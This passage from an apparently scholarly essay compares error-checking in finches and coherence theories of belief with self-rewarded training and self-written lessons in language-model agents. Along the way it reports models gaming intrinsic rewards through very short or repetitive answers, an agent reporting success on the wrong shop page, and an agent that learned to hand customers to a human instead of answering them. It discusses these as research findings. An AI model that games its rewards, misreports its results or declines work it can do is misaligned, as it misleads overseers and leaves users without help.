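The two standards also differ in what happens when the learner optimises for them as far as it can. If Gong and colleagues are right, the finch's circuit is least active when the song is close to the tutor's, so a bird that minimises the error ends up with a good copy. A reward model's score has no known optimum of this kind. The highest-scoring answer may be one that no person has ever seen, and further training makes the language model more likely to find it.

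The finch has this safety because he hardly generalises. His standard covers one song, the only one he practises. He can use it to judge any other sound wrong at a given moment, including a sound that females might like better, but not to judge a different song. A reward model, by contrast, is useful only because it scores answers to questions that its judges never considered, and over-optimisation starts with those answers.

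The inherited biases also have different effects. When a finch copies an isolate's song, his bias moves it towards the song that other zebra finches sing. The bias is at least part of how a normal song comes about, though Fehér and colleagues leave open whether females prefer the result. A reward model inherits its bias from the text its base model learned from, and nothing ensures that this bias moves the model towards what the people making the comparisons wanted.

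## Checking oneself by confidence and agreement

A finch that practises alone still compares his song with his tutor's, and a language model in training usually has a reward model that learned from people's choices. An agent with no tutor, judge or reward can still check itself by looking for conflicts among its own beliefs, or by favouring the answers it is most confident in.

### Two speed gauges

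Bielecka and Miłkowski contrast two ways of controlling an engine. James Watt's governor has a pair of weights that swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up, partly closing the steam valve. If the linkage slips, the governor will hold the engine at the wrong speed and cannot detect the fault. A more advanced controller might have two independent speed gauges. If one shows 100 turns a minute and the other 130, the controller can detect that at least one is wrong without knowing the true speed.

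Bielecka and Miłkowski think an agent can detect its own errors in a similar way, by finding that its beliefs don't fit together. On their account, checking beliefs against other beliefs is enough to reveal some mistakes, even if, as the sceptic complained, that is the only check we have. Their earlier chapter, *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, describes the check as purely computational. The mechanism compares two states, which doesn't require any prior understanding of what either is about, so the account isn't circular.

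No agent can check all its beliefs for consistency at once, because even a hundred beliefs, each either true or false, have about 10^30 possible combinations. Bielecka and Miłkowski accept that full coherence is unattainable and require only that the agent be able to find some of its inconsistencies.

The older and more serious problem is that a coherent set of beliefs can be false. For example, two speed gauges attached to the same slipping belt will agree on the wrong speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* calls this problem the isolation objection. If coherence is only a relation among beliefs, it is hard to see why it should be evidence about the world. There may also be many equally coherent sets of beliefs that contradict one another.

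Defenders of coherence often reply with an analogy from C. I. Lewis, in which several witnesses agree although none is reliable enough alone to convict anyone. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects. Each witness names the right one 40% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If two witnesses independently name the same person, the probability that they are right is 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²/9), or 80%. But if the second witness only repeats the first, the probability is still 40%.

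Agreement is good evidence when the sources would have made different mistakes. In *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?*, a commentary on a book by Bielecka, Gładziejewski (2020) defends coherence as a guide to truth, all else being equal. He discusses cases from perception, movement, memory and cognitive dissonance in which pursuing coherence seems to systematically produce false representations, and argues that none is a real counterexample. Even if he is right about coherence in general, an agent that has only its own beliefs to go on may be unable to tell whether all else is equal. For example, Argyris's consultants had a coherent explanation of their poor results when they blamed arrogant clients.

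### Confidence in place of a reward

People can get better at telling very similar sights apart through practice, even if nobody tells them which answers were right. In 2016, Matthias Guggenmos and colleagues proposed that confidence takes the place of the missing reward. Their participants judged the tilt of patterns hidden in visual noise and rated their confidence, without feedback, while lying in a brain scanner.

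In one model, the learner compares its confidence in each judgement with the confidence it expected to have. If it expected to be 60% confident and is 80% confident, the difference of +0.2 works like a positive temporal-difference error and strengthens the connections that led to the judgement. Brain areas that respond to unexpected rewards also responded to unexpected confidence, and the strength of this response predicted how much each person improved.

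Learning from one's own confidence can work because a clear view of a pattern tends to produce both a correct judgement and high confidence. But someone who systematically misreads a certain tilt can also be confident, and the same process will then strengthen the mistake.

In a 2022 experiment by a team that included Guggenmos, confidence reinforced itself. Participants learned from feedback which options paid well, then kept choosing without it. They became more confident and more consistent, although they had learned nothing new about the payoffs. Confidence can also make people worse at using new evidence. In 2020, Max Rollwage and colleagues found that after a confident decision, people's brains processed further evidence for it more strongly and almost stopped processing evidence against it.

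### Rewarding the most common answer

Engineers can give language models an intrinsic reward, computed only from a model's own outputs or confidence. In the most common method, which needs no answer key, the model attempts a maths problem several times, say eight. The training program finds the most frequent final answer and gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that reached it and 0 to the rest.

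Taking a majority vote over several attempts helps if the model is usually right. If it gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority of nine attempts will be right 73% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right just 27% of the time. These figures assume that the attempts err independently, but whatever misleads the model on one attempt is likely to mislead it on others.

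The effect on training depends partly on the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model's starting point. The training objective is the average reward minus this penalty, which is *b* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy gives the majority answer with probability *p*, and training changes this to *p*′. The average reward is then *p*′. The reward treats all attempts with the majority answer alike, and likewise all the others, so the divergence simplifies to

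*p*′ ln(*p*′/*p*) + (1 − *p*′) ln((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)).

Raising *p*′ is worthwhile until the extra penalty equals the extra reward. This happens when

1 = *b* ln[ (*p*′/(1 − *p*′)) / (*p*/(1 − *p*)) ].

So the best policy multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/*b*), which gives

*p*′ = *p*e^(1/*b*) / (*p*e^(1/*b*) + 1 − *p*).

With *b* = 1, the odds go up by a factor of about 2.72, so an answer that the model gave 40% of the time rises to 64%. If the original model remained the reference policy, the probability would stay there. But if the current model becomes the new reference in each round, the odds go up by the same factor again each time, and the probability rises to 83% and then 93%.

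The formula has no term for whether the answer is right. If the correct answer started in second place at 35%, it would fall to 21%, 10% and 4% over the same three rounds.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, use this formula to analyse majority-vote training. They prove that the model's answer eventually becomes certain if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely. Actual training moves only part of the way in each round, so the process is slower than in the example. They extend the analysis to other intrinsic rewards and conclude that all of them mainly sharpen preferences the model already had.

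### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues tested five such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, using about 17,000 maths problems for training. They tuned the settings for each reward separately. Some of the rewards depend on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model writes one at a time, and on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token.

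| Reward | What it favours | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Predictions far from an even spread over all tokens | Slow decline |
| Probability | Answers whose tokens have a high combined probability | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low uncertainty at each token | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the tokens | Repetition |

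The probability reward favours short answers because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. If each token has a probability of 90%, ten together have a probability of about 35%, and a hundred about 0.003%. The two entropy rewards average over the tokens instead, so the model can raise its score by adding predictable text, such as repeated phrases. Both failures come from the formulas used, and better ones might avoid them.

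The decline under majority voting is harder to attribute to the formula. At first, this training matched or beat training on the correct answers when tested on competition problems. Then the model's answers agreed with one another more and more while its accuracy fell. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of attempts per problem and the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. In the most stable one they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

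To see how training affected individual answers, researchers trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with the trajectory-level entropy reward. In 22 cases, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more confident. The preferred answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

In the two runs that ended well, the attempt with the highest reward was usually correct even though the model's preferred answer was not. So confidence corrected some mistakes, but only where the model already produced the right answer with more confidence than the wrong one.

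### How wrong answers can help

He and colleagues also trained the model on six problems, again one at a time, for which the highest-reward attempt was mostly wrong. Training strengthened these mistakes, yet the model's answers changed from wrong to right on two other problems that it had not trained on in those runs. Confidence was already a good guide on those two problems, which had also improved when the model trained on them directly. The test therefore shows that such transfer is possible, but not that it is common.

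A larger experiment used 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and had received more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers in training were correct, but the model's scores on two sets of competition problems had gone up.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for why training on majority answers can help even on problems where the majority is wrong. Each problem in a batch contributes a proposed change to the model's weights, and training applies the sum. Because every problem uses the same weights, the rest of the batch affects the model's output on a problem far more than that problem's own label does. In the paper's measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch of one training run, the majority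 answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

This works only if the wrong labels push the weights in unrelated directions. A hundred equal pushes in unrelated directions mostly cancel, typically adding up to only about ten times one push, while a hundred in the same direction add up to a hundred times one push. Correct labels share a direction, so they outweigh the wrong ones in a large enough batch. Wilson and colleagues estimate that this starts to happen at about 40 or 50 problems per batch for the model they trained, and they used 256.

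They tested the idea by corrupting correct labels in two ways and comparing the resulting update with the uncorrupted one. On their scale, 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. When they reversed about 20% of the labels at random, the estimate was 1.01, which exceeds 1 only through sampling error. When they instead reversed the same share by marking the longest correct attempts as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, the estimate fell to 0.29. With 31% reversed this way, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly against the uncorrupted one. Majority voting scored 0.997.

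An agent can therefore learn a lot from a standard that is often wrong, provided the standard's mistakes have little in common. But Wilson and colleagues needed the correct answers to find this out. An agent with only its own votes can't measure whether its mistakes are systematic, as they would be if they came from a widespread misconception.

Training with correct answers still produced the better model. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with correct answers, and tested it on 500 new problems with 64 attempts at each. Before training, the majority answer was right on 74.7% of the new problems. After 20 steps, this had risen to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and 84.5% with correct answers. Single-attempt accuracy rose by similar amounts, 23.7 and 26.2 percentage points respectively. So majority-vote rewards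 mostly taught the model to give in one attempt an answer it would already have reached by voting.

Majority-vote training also corrected a few wrong majority answers. Of the 134 hardest test problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. Thirteen of these had a correct one afterwards, about three times as many as one would expect from drawing new samples. The model hadn't trained on these problems, so the corrections must have come from training on others.

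It is uncertain how much of the benefit comes from the votes themselves. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. He and colleagues cite work that attributes the early gains to learning the expected answer format. A model that learns to finish its working and state its answer clearly will score higher, even if it learned to do so from a wrong answer.

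### Why more problems can be worse

He and colleagues found that the model stayed stable over 600 steps with 32 or 128 training problems, but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. The number of problems would not matter much if training only sharpened the model's answers to each problem separately. The researchers suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32.

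Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect with a simplified model. Each of *N* problems has two possible answers, plus and minus, and the learner's leaning on problem *i* is

*z*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + λ*v*.

A positive *z*ᵢ favours plus, and a larger one means more confidence. The number *u*ᵢ is specific to that problem. All the problems share *v*, which might stand for a general preference for plus, and λ is the strength of *v*'s influence.

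Suppose the learner favours plus on half the problems and minus on the other half. Their effects on *v* cancel at first, until chance in the sampling tips *v* slightly towards plus. The learner then becomes a little more confident on the plus problems and a little less confident on the minus problems. With three samples per vote, a problem's effect on *v* increases with confidence until the favoured answer's probability reaches about 79%. Below that level, the plus problems therefore have more effect than the minus problems, and the imbalance grows. Above it, they have less effect, which counteracts the shift towards plus.

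The outcome depends on whether the learner becomes confident on each problem before the imbalance grows. In a small set, it trains on each problem often enough to become confident first. In a large set, each *u*ᵢ receives only 1/*N* of the training signal, while *v* receives signals from all the problems. The imbalance then has time to reverse the learner's answers on the problems where it favoured minus. The learner ends up answering plus to everything, which makes its votes unanimous and its reward perfect.

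Ding derives a critical number of problems at which this becomes likely. With three samples, the average push towards a favoured answer of probability *p* is *F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is largest, at 0.096, when *p* is 0.79. The critical number is then about

2.6 / (λ² ln(0.096/*F*)),

where *F* is the push at the start and 2.6 is a constant that Ding estimated from simulations. For λ = 0.1 and a starting probability of 62%, the formula gives roughly 500 problems, and collapse became likely at 536 in the simulations. If the learner starts with a probability above 79% on every problem, it doesn't collapse however many problems there are.

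Ding then trained a small neural network to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The reward came from a majority vote among the network's own answers, and in many runs the network collapsed, giving the same answer to every input. Ding also built a version whose preference reversed whenever the two halves of the input were swapped. This version could not learn a preference for one answer shared across all inputs, and it never collapsed. When Ding added a shared preference back, the collapses returned, and they became more frequent as the preference got stronger. This is good evidence that shared preferences cause the collapse in this network, though nobody has run the same test on a language model.

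The theory predicted individual outcomes less well. Predictions from the initial network were on the correct side of 50% in 71% of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time. One reason was that the connections between problems changed during training.

Ding also tried to remedy this with an extra reward for using both answers about equally often. The reward prevented the uniform answers, but the network's accuracy still fell to chance. The network settled on a confident, evenly balanced pattern of answers unrelated to the sums. This is a small example of the isolation objection, since the network's answers to each problem agreed with one another but had no tendency to be right.

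Wilson and colleagues found that errors on different problems have almost no direction in common, but their runs lasted only 20 steps. Over the nine steps for which they tracked the errors, these accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. A weak shared tendency could be harmless over 20 steps and still dominate after 1,000, so their results may be compatible with Ding's. Neither paper followed a language model long enough to show whether such a tendency comes to dominate.

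Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems, because errors could build up if a model keeps returning to the same problems. But He and colleagues' model returned to the same 32 problems at each of 600 steps without collapsing. Repetition seems safe when it makes the model certain of a few answers before they can affect its other answers, even if some of those few are wrong.

### What the model had learned before

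*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that rewards based on a model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers work for few models. Majority voting produced lasting gains only for a Qwen model that had already trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. A general-purpose Qwen model improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting tested.

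The important difference between the Llama models, which did badly, and the Qwen models, which did well, was in their reasoning. On maths problems, Llama often reached a correct answer through steps that didn't support it, according to another language model used as a judge. A majority vote compares only final answers, so it rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound argument. Rahman and colleagues had first suspected that the unsuccessful models produced too little variety, but Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's.

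A further experiment varied what a Llama model learned before it started to reward itself. One version was trained on full worked reasoning for 43,500 maths problems, and another on only the final solutions to the same problems. Only the version trained on the reasoning improved under majority voting. The gains were larger if the model had first been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

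A model can gain the ability to learn from its own votes, but here that ability came from material that others had supplied. Rahman and colleagues had also kept only the worked examples that ended in a correct answer, so an outside check had shaped the model before its self-rewarded training began.

He and colleagues used the same dependence as a test. They trained seven models by majority vote, with settings that made them collapse quickly, and counted the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards were accurate. The counts ranged from 14 to 195. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers. How long a model can safely learn from itself therefore seems to depend mainly on how often its confident answers were right before this training.

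### Asking a model to look again

A user can also ask a language model to check its own answer, which leaves its weights unchanged. Early results were discouraging. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school maths problems, without telling it which answers were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after a second. The model sometimes abandoned correct answers, perhaps because the request implied an error.

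Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) shows that models sometimes fail to correct their own mistakes even when they have the knowledge to do so. Tsui placed the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The fourteen models tested often corrected the user's mistake but carried on from their own, a "blind spot" that Tsui put at 64.5% on average. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3%. Tsui suggests that the blind spot arises because most training examples contain finished, correct answers, and few show someone making a mistake and then fixing it. Models trained by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of their attempts corrected themselves more readily.

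He and colleagues used a model's checks on its own work as a reward. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 7 and 9 and a target of 30, finding 3 × 7 + 9 may take several tries, but checking it takes a moment. The model proposed a solution and then, in response to a second prompt, judged whether it was correct.

This worked much better than the trajectory-level entropy reward. At around step 200, the accuracy of the model's judgements fell as it began to find solutions that it wrongly approved. Accuracy then recovered, while the share of truly correct solutions kept rising. However, the method was sensitive to the wording of the checking prompt. The base model learned with only one of two prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

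He and colleagues list this check as an external reward because checking is easier than solving. But the model still does the checking, and a model that has learned the rules of Countdown wrongly would accept solutions that break them. The check's advantage is that it compares two different procedures, searching for a solution and calculating its result. These are more independent than two runs of the same procedure, though they still share the model's weights.

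### Compilers and proof checkers

A verifier is a check whose result does not depend on the agent's opinion. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the language's rules, however confident the author is. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the steps and assumptions before it. Lean can often check in seconds a proof that might take a mathematician years to find.

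He et al. argue that rewards from verifiers are the more promising way to keep improving a model. A majority vote changes as the model changes, whereas a compiler applies the same rules however strong the model is. They also point out that solutions to many problems are easy to check. For example, a program can test a proposed solution to an integration problem by comparing numerical values at a few points.

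A verifier checks only what somebody has specified, though. Suppose a program must sort names alphabetically, and its tests contain only lower-case names. The program can pass them all and still put "Zoe" before "adam", because many programming languages sort capital letters first. Likewise, a proof checker can guarantee that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. AlphaProof, for example, trained on millions of problems that software had translated into formal language, and a correct proof earned the reward even if the problem was badly translated.

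It is debatable whether an agent that learns from a verifier is learning from its own experience. In one sense it clearly is, because the agent writes a program, runs it and sees it fail without anyone having to review the attempt. It therefore meets the weakest condition for learning alone, which is that other people do not correct it.

But people wrote the compiler's rules and usually the tests as well. When a test fails, the agent learns that it has broken a standard that people chose, just as they chose the thermostat's 68 degrees. A chasm is different, because nobody had to decide what counts as falling into it.

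An agent could write its own tests and so depend less on other people, but if it has misunderstood the task, its program and its tests are likely to contain the same misunderstanding and agree with each other. A system called Absolute Zero avoids part of this difficulty by creating its own programming problems and running code to get the answers, so it needs no problems or solutions written by people. Running the code shows what a program does, even if the agent expected something else. For example, the agent can discover that its program sorts "Zoe" before "adam", but not whether that order is wrong.

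## What AI agents carry over from their own failures

A language-model agent reads a task, calls a tool such as a search engine or an email program, reads the result, and continues until it finishes or runs out of steps. Its weights usually stay the same throughout, so it starts the next task with the same model. If it discovers today that its program sorts "Zoe" before "adam", it will have to discover this again tomorrow unless it keeps a record.

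The common remedy is to have the agent write notes for itself. After a task, the model reads the record of what it did and writes a lesson, which a program stores. When a new task arrives, the program selects lessons that seem relevant and adds them to the text the model reads, and this change in input changes how the agent behaves.

*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that failed to move a calendar event to another date because it created a new event and left the old one in place. It drew the lesson that it should delete the original after creating the replacement. In a later task it had to replace several wine tastings with events under another name, and it cited the lesson each time it deleted an old event. The instructions for that task already included deleting the tastings, so the lesson may have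 affected only the order of the steps.

The agent learned from its own failure that leaving the old event in place is a mistake. This gives it a standard of error for a single step. The question is whether such lessons also help with tasks it has never tried.

### Learning only from failed tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, tested this with agents that started with no lessons. After each failed task, the agent updated its store of lessons using the record of that attempt. It left the store unchanged after a success.

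The experimenters used an official checker to separate failures from successes, but they did not show the agents its verdicts or tell them that they were learning only from failures. The agents still received ordinary responses to their actions, such as an error message after an invalid command.

Zhao and colleagues compared three frameworks for storing lessons. ReasoningBank stores short pieces of advice and retrieves the relevant ones. SkillOpt revises a single instruction document and keeps a revision only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks. Evo-Harness maintains general strategies along with procedures for particular kinds of task. None of them changes the model's weights.

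They used ten models, from a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not test every model with every framework. The four environments were ALFWorld, where agents do household chores through text commands; τ²-Bench-Verified, where they handle customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company; WebArena-Verified, which uses working websites; and WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products.

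For each model, the experimenters chose tasks that it had failed in all three attempts. They aimed for 200 chores, 50 customer-service tasks, 80 shopping tasks and 30 tasks on each of four websites. After each update, the agent retried the tasks that had led to that update, to measure its recovery rate. At intervals it also attempted a fixed set of held-out tasks, once each, without writing new lessons.

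With ReasoningBank, the agents completed between 3.5% and 15.4% of the website tasks they had previously failed. In WebShop, which gives partial credit for purchases that meet some of the requirements, average scores on the retried tasks ranged from 2.5% to 11.8%. But most scores on held-out tasks stayed about the same or fell.

| Model and framework | Environment | Held-out score before | Held-out score after |
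|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, ReasoningBank | Reddit site | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, ReasoningBank | Reddit site | 55.6% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReasoningBank | Shop administration site | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | WebShop | 31.1% | 23.8% |
| GLM-5.1, SkillOpt | WebShop | 27.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | WebShop | 21.6% | 32.2% |

Some of these changes may be due to chance. The Reddit site had only 27 held-out tasks, and the larger Qwen model's fall amounts to two of them. The smaller model's fall, from seven tasks to two, is less likely to be chance. The better evidence is that sustained improvement was rare across many combinations of model, framework and environment.

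Zhao and colleagues also gave three of the models more experience by running them on 800 household tasks with each framework. The agents kept repairing some failures, but the held-out gains remained limited. Qwen3.5-27B got worse with Evo-Harness, and Qwen3.5-4B levelled off with SkillOpt.

Luck may also have inflated the recovery rates. A model that solves a task 20% of the time has a 41% chance of failing it four times in a row, three times during selection and once during the run. Its next attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding even if the lesson is useless.

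### Faulty lessons

Zhao and colleagues hired three people to compare the agents' lessons with the records of the failed attempts. They found four kinds of fault. An agent might credit behaviour that contributed to the failure (false success), blame the wrong cause (misattribution), drop a condition that made an observation true (distortion), or turn an unsupported judgement into an instruction likely to cause more failures (harmful guidance). The table gives the percentage of updates with each fault under Evo-Harness, the only framework for which the annotators reviewed both models. One update could have several faults.

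| Fault | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | ALFWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol | τ²-Bench, Qwen3.5-27B | τ²-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | WebShop, Qwen3.5-27B | WebShop, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 29.9 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 31.7 | 28.2 | 19.7 |
| Misattribution | 38.6 | 31.0 | 44.2 | 39.0 | 32.4 | 24.6 |
| Distortion | 31.5 | 25.7 | 34.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Harmful guidance | 36.2 | 23.9 | 32.6 | 26.8 | 36.6 | 23.0 |

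GPT-5.6 Sol had the lower rate in ten of the twelve comparisons, but its rates were still around a quarter. Qwen3.5-27B often did worse with the other frameworks. With ReasoningBank, 53.2% of its customer-service updates gave the wrong cause for the failure, and with SkillOpt, 43.8% of its household updates credited behaviour that had contributed to the failure.

In one household task, an agent had thirty steps to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent the first twenty going through ten drawers. It then found the statue on the first shelf, left it there, and searched for the lamp until it ran out of steps. In the lesson it drew from this attempt, the agent praised its search and recommended checking every container of one type, in numerical order, before trying another type. It had found the statue, and nobody had told it that the task had failed.

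Another agent had to open a shop's "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves" page. It opened "Racks, Shelves & Drawers", decided that this was close enough, and reported success. The lesson it drew was to confirm the current category from the labels on the page, which it had already done correctly. Its mistake was to accept a similar name as the right one. It needed a stricter standard, but its lesson left the standard unchanged.

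In WebShop, an agent must go back from a results page before it can start a new search. One agent learned this from an error message but recorded the rule that it must always go back from a results page. An agent that followed this rule could never open a product.

After failing to help a customer find a phone setting, a customer-service agent adopted the rule that it should hand customers over to a human after three unsuccessful explanations. In a later task, a customer asked exactly which buttons to press, and the agent was about to tell them when it recalled the rule and handed them over instead. In another, the agent had caused the confusion itself by telling the customer to look for menu items named after internal diagnostic tools. It failed both tasks. Zhao and colleagues did not rerun them without the rule, so the agent might have failed anyway. But it had learned to attempt less,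 much as Argyris's consultants proposed to promise less.

### Correct lessons that did not help

Zhao and colleagues tested whether better diagnosis would help by keeping only lessons that people had verified as correct. They used five configurations, two with Qwen3.5-27B and ReasoningBank and three with GPT-5.6 Sol and Evo-Harness. The agents repaired slightly more of their old failures in all five, but in four the final held-out score was no higher than without lessons. Though correct, the lessons remained tied to particular steps and conditions in the original tasks.

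The experimenters then relaxed the rules for Qwen3.5-27B. In one variation, the agent received the checker's verdict, which was sometimes very detailed. For a customer-service task, it could include the exact action the agent should have taken, even the new address to enter. In another, the agent could return to the environment for ten more turns to investigate a failure before writing the lesson. Both changes improved held-out scores only modestly, and allowing twenty turns was little better than ten.

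Learning from successes helped more, giving the highest final scores on all four websites and in WebShop with SkillOpt. A mixture of successes and failures also helped, though generally less. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a successful record shows how to combine useful actions into a complete procedure, which is hard to work out from failures. For example, a failed attempt at a ten-step task may not include the last five steps.

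A weakness of this comparison is that the agents learned from different tasks as well as different outcomes. The successful records came from tasks the model had solved in all three attempts, and the failed ones from tasks it had failed in all three. Lessons from easier tasks may apply to more of the held-out tasks, whatever the outcome.

### Two more favourable results

Allard and colleagues found that lessons from failure worked better than lessons from success. They tested GPT-5-mini on Gaia2, a simulated phone with 12 applications and 101 tools. The agent wrote lessons from 244 tasks, then attempted 76 new ones three times each. The new tasks used the same applications but different contacts, files and calendar entries. For each new task, a stronger model, GPT-5.2, chose the twenty most relevant lessons.

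| Lessons available | Execution tasks | Search tasks | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% | 53.6% | 48.3% |
| From failures and successes | 51.4% | 60.7% | 56.1% |
| From failures only | 50.0% | 67.9% | 58.9% |
| From successes only | 52.1% | 47.6% | 49.9% |

The advantage of failure-only lessons comes entirely from the search tasks, where the agent has to find information. Allard and colleagues suggest that failures help there by ruling out bad strategies. On execution tasks, where the agent has to carry out a series of actions, success-only lessons did slightly better. The average weights the two types equally, although there were only 28 search tasks and 48 execution tasks. If each task counts equally, failure-only lessons score about 57% and success-only lessons about 50%.

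Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, stored lessons in a different form, as adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that can be attached to a model and removed. When their agent fails, it writes up to 24 short examples of better procedure, and a training program uses them to make an adapter. The model's original weights don't change, and each adapter trains at most about 0.02% as many parameters as the model contains. Making one takes about eight minutes on a single high-end processor.

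They tested transfer on GAIA, a set of research questions with short answers at three levels of difficulty. The agent, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model, made 28 adapters from easiest-level questions it had failed. It then attempted 86 harder questions and got 35 right, or 40.7%. When it failed one, a program loaded the adapter whose original task had the most similar description, and the agent tried again. It got nine more right, raising its score to 51.2%.

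The agent also got a second attempt at every question it failed. Without any adapter, it answered 37 of the 86 questions (43%) within two attempts, so a second attempt alone would account for about two of the nine extra answers. The method normally allows a third attempt with the adapter removed. If that attempt counted here, the fair comparison would be with three attempts without an adapter. In a test on all 165 GAIA questions, where the agent made a new adapter for each failure, 7 of the 28 repairs came from the third attempt.

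### How far the differences explain the disagreement

The three experiments differ in ways that affect what their scores mean.

| | What the agent knew about its failures | Weights | Test tasks | When it used the lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, main test | No verdict, only responses to its actions | Unchanged | New tasks in the same environment | From the start of every task |
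| Allard and colleagues | Success or failure | Unchanged | Same applications, different data | From the start of every task |
| Kansal and colleagues | Success or failure, and a broad reason such as "wrong answer" | Original weights unchanged, adapters added | Harder questions, same tools | Only after a failed first attempt |

The last column explains most of the conflict with Kansal and colleagues. Their program loaded an adapter only after the checker had rejected the first answer, so a bad adapter could waste a retry but could not lower the score. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, agents had one attempt and used their lessons throughout, so a bad lesson could make them fail a task they would otherwise have completed.

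When Kansal and colleagues deliberately loaded the least relevant adapter, the agent repaired 9.6% of its failures, fewer than it repaired by just trying again. Their full method repaired 27.7%.

The results of Allard and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Zhao and colleagues, because the agents in both experiments used written lessons from the start of each task. Whether the agent knew the outcome explains part of the difference. When Allard and colleagues withheld the outcome, the agent's judgement of whether it had succeeded was correct only 70% of the time. Its score with lessons of both kinds fell from 56.1% to 51.2%, which removed nearly two thirds of the gain over having no lessons. But this can't explain the whole difference, since Zhao and colleagues' agents improved only modestly when they received the checker's verdicts.

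The choice of failures probably matters too. Zhao and colleagues selected tasks that the model had failed repeatedly. GPT-5-mini could already do about half the Gaia2 tasks, so many of its failures may have been near misses, such as leaving one extra event in a calendar. A useful lesson is easier to write about one mistake in a sound procedure than about an attempt that was wrong from the start. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

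Allard and colleagues got their gains without changing any weights, so weight changes don't explain the disagreement, though they may affect the size of the gains. In Kansal and colleagues' comparison on GAIA, lessons accumulated in a text file repaired 18.1% of failures, compared with 27.7% for separate adapters.

Zhao and colleagues' test tasks were not clearly more remote either, since all three teams tested new tasks with familiar tools. The kind of task may matter more. Both studies that compared successes with failures found successes at least as useful when the agent had to carry out a procedure. Allard and colleagues also tried τ²-bench, the original version of the customer-service test. Their agent knew the outcomes and learned from both successes and failures, but its score rose only from 36.7% to 38.0%, and on the phone company's tasks it fell from 30.0% to 28.3%. The two sets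 of results are therefore much closer on similar tasks.

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that timing matters. ACE, an existing system, showed the agent its lessons throughout each task. When the researchers removed the lessons about failures, the agent's average score rose from 0.335 to 0.391 on new WebShop tasks and from 0.562 to 0.643 on a web-navigation test. One agent with such lessons had found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

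Their own system shows the agent a lesson only when it detects a matching failure, such as a repeated search, and it scored 0.495 and 0.729 on the same tests. Some of the improvement came from the system also correcting invalid commands. The timing of lessons doesn't explain the success of Allard and colleagues, whose lessons also stayed in view, though a stronger model had chosen them for each task. The disagreement is only partly resolved, because no experiment has varied the timing, the verdicts and the difficulty of the original tasks together.

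### When to trust a self-written lesson

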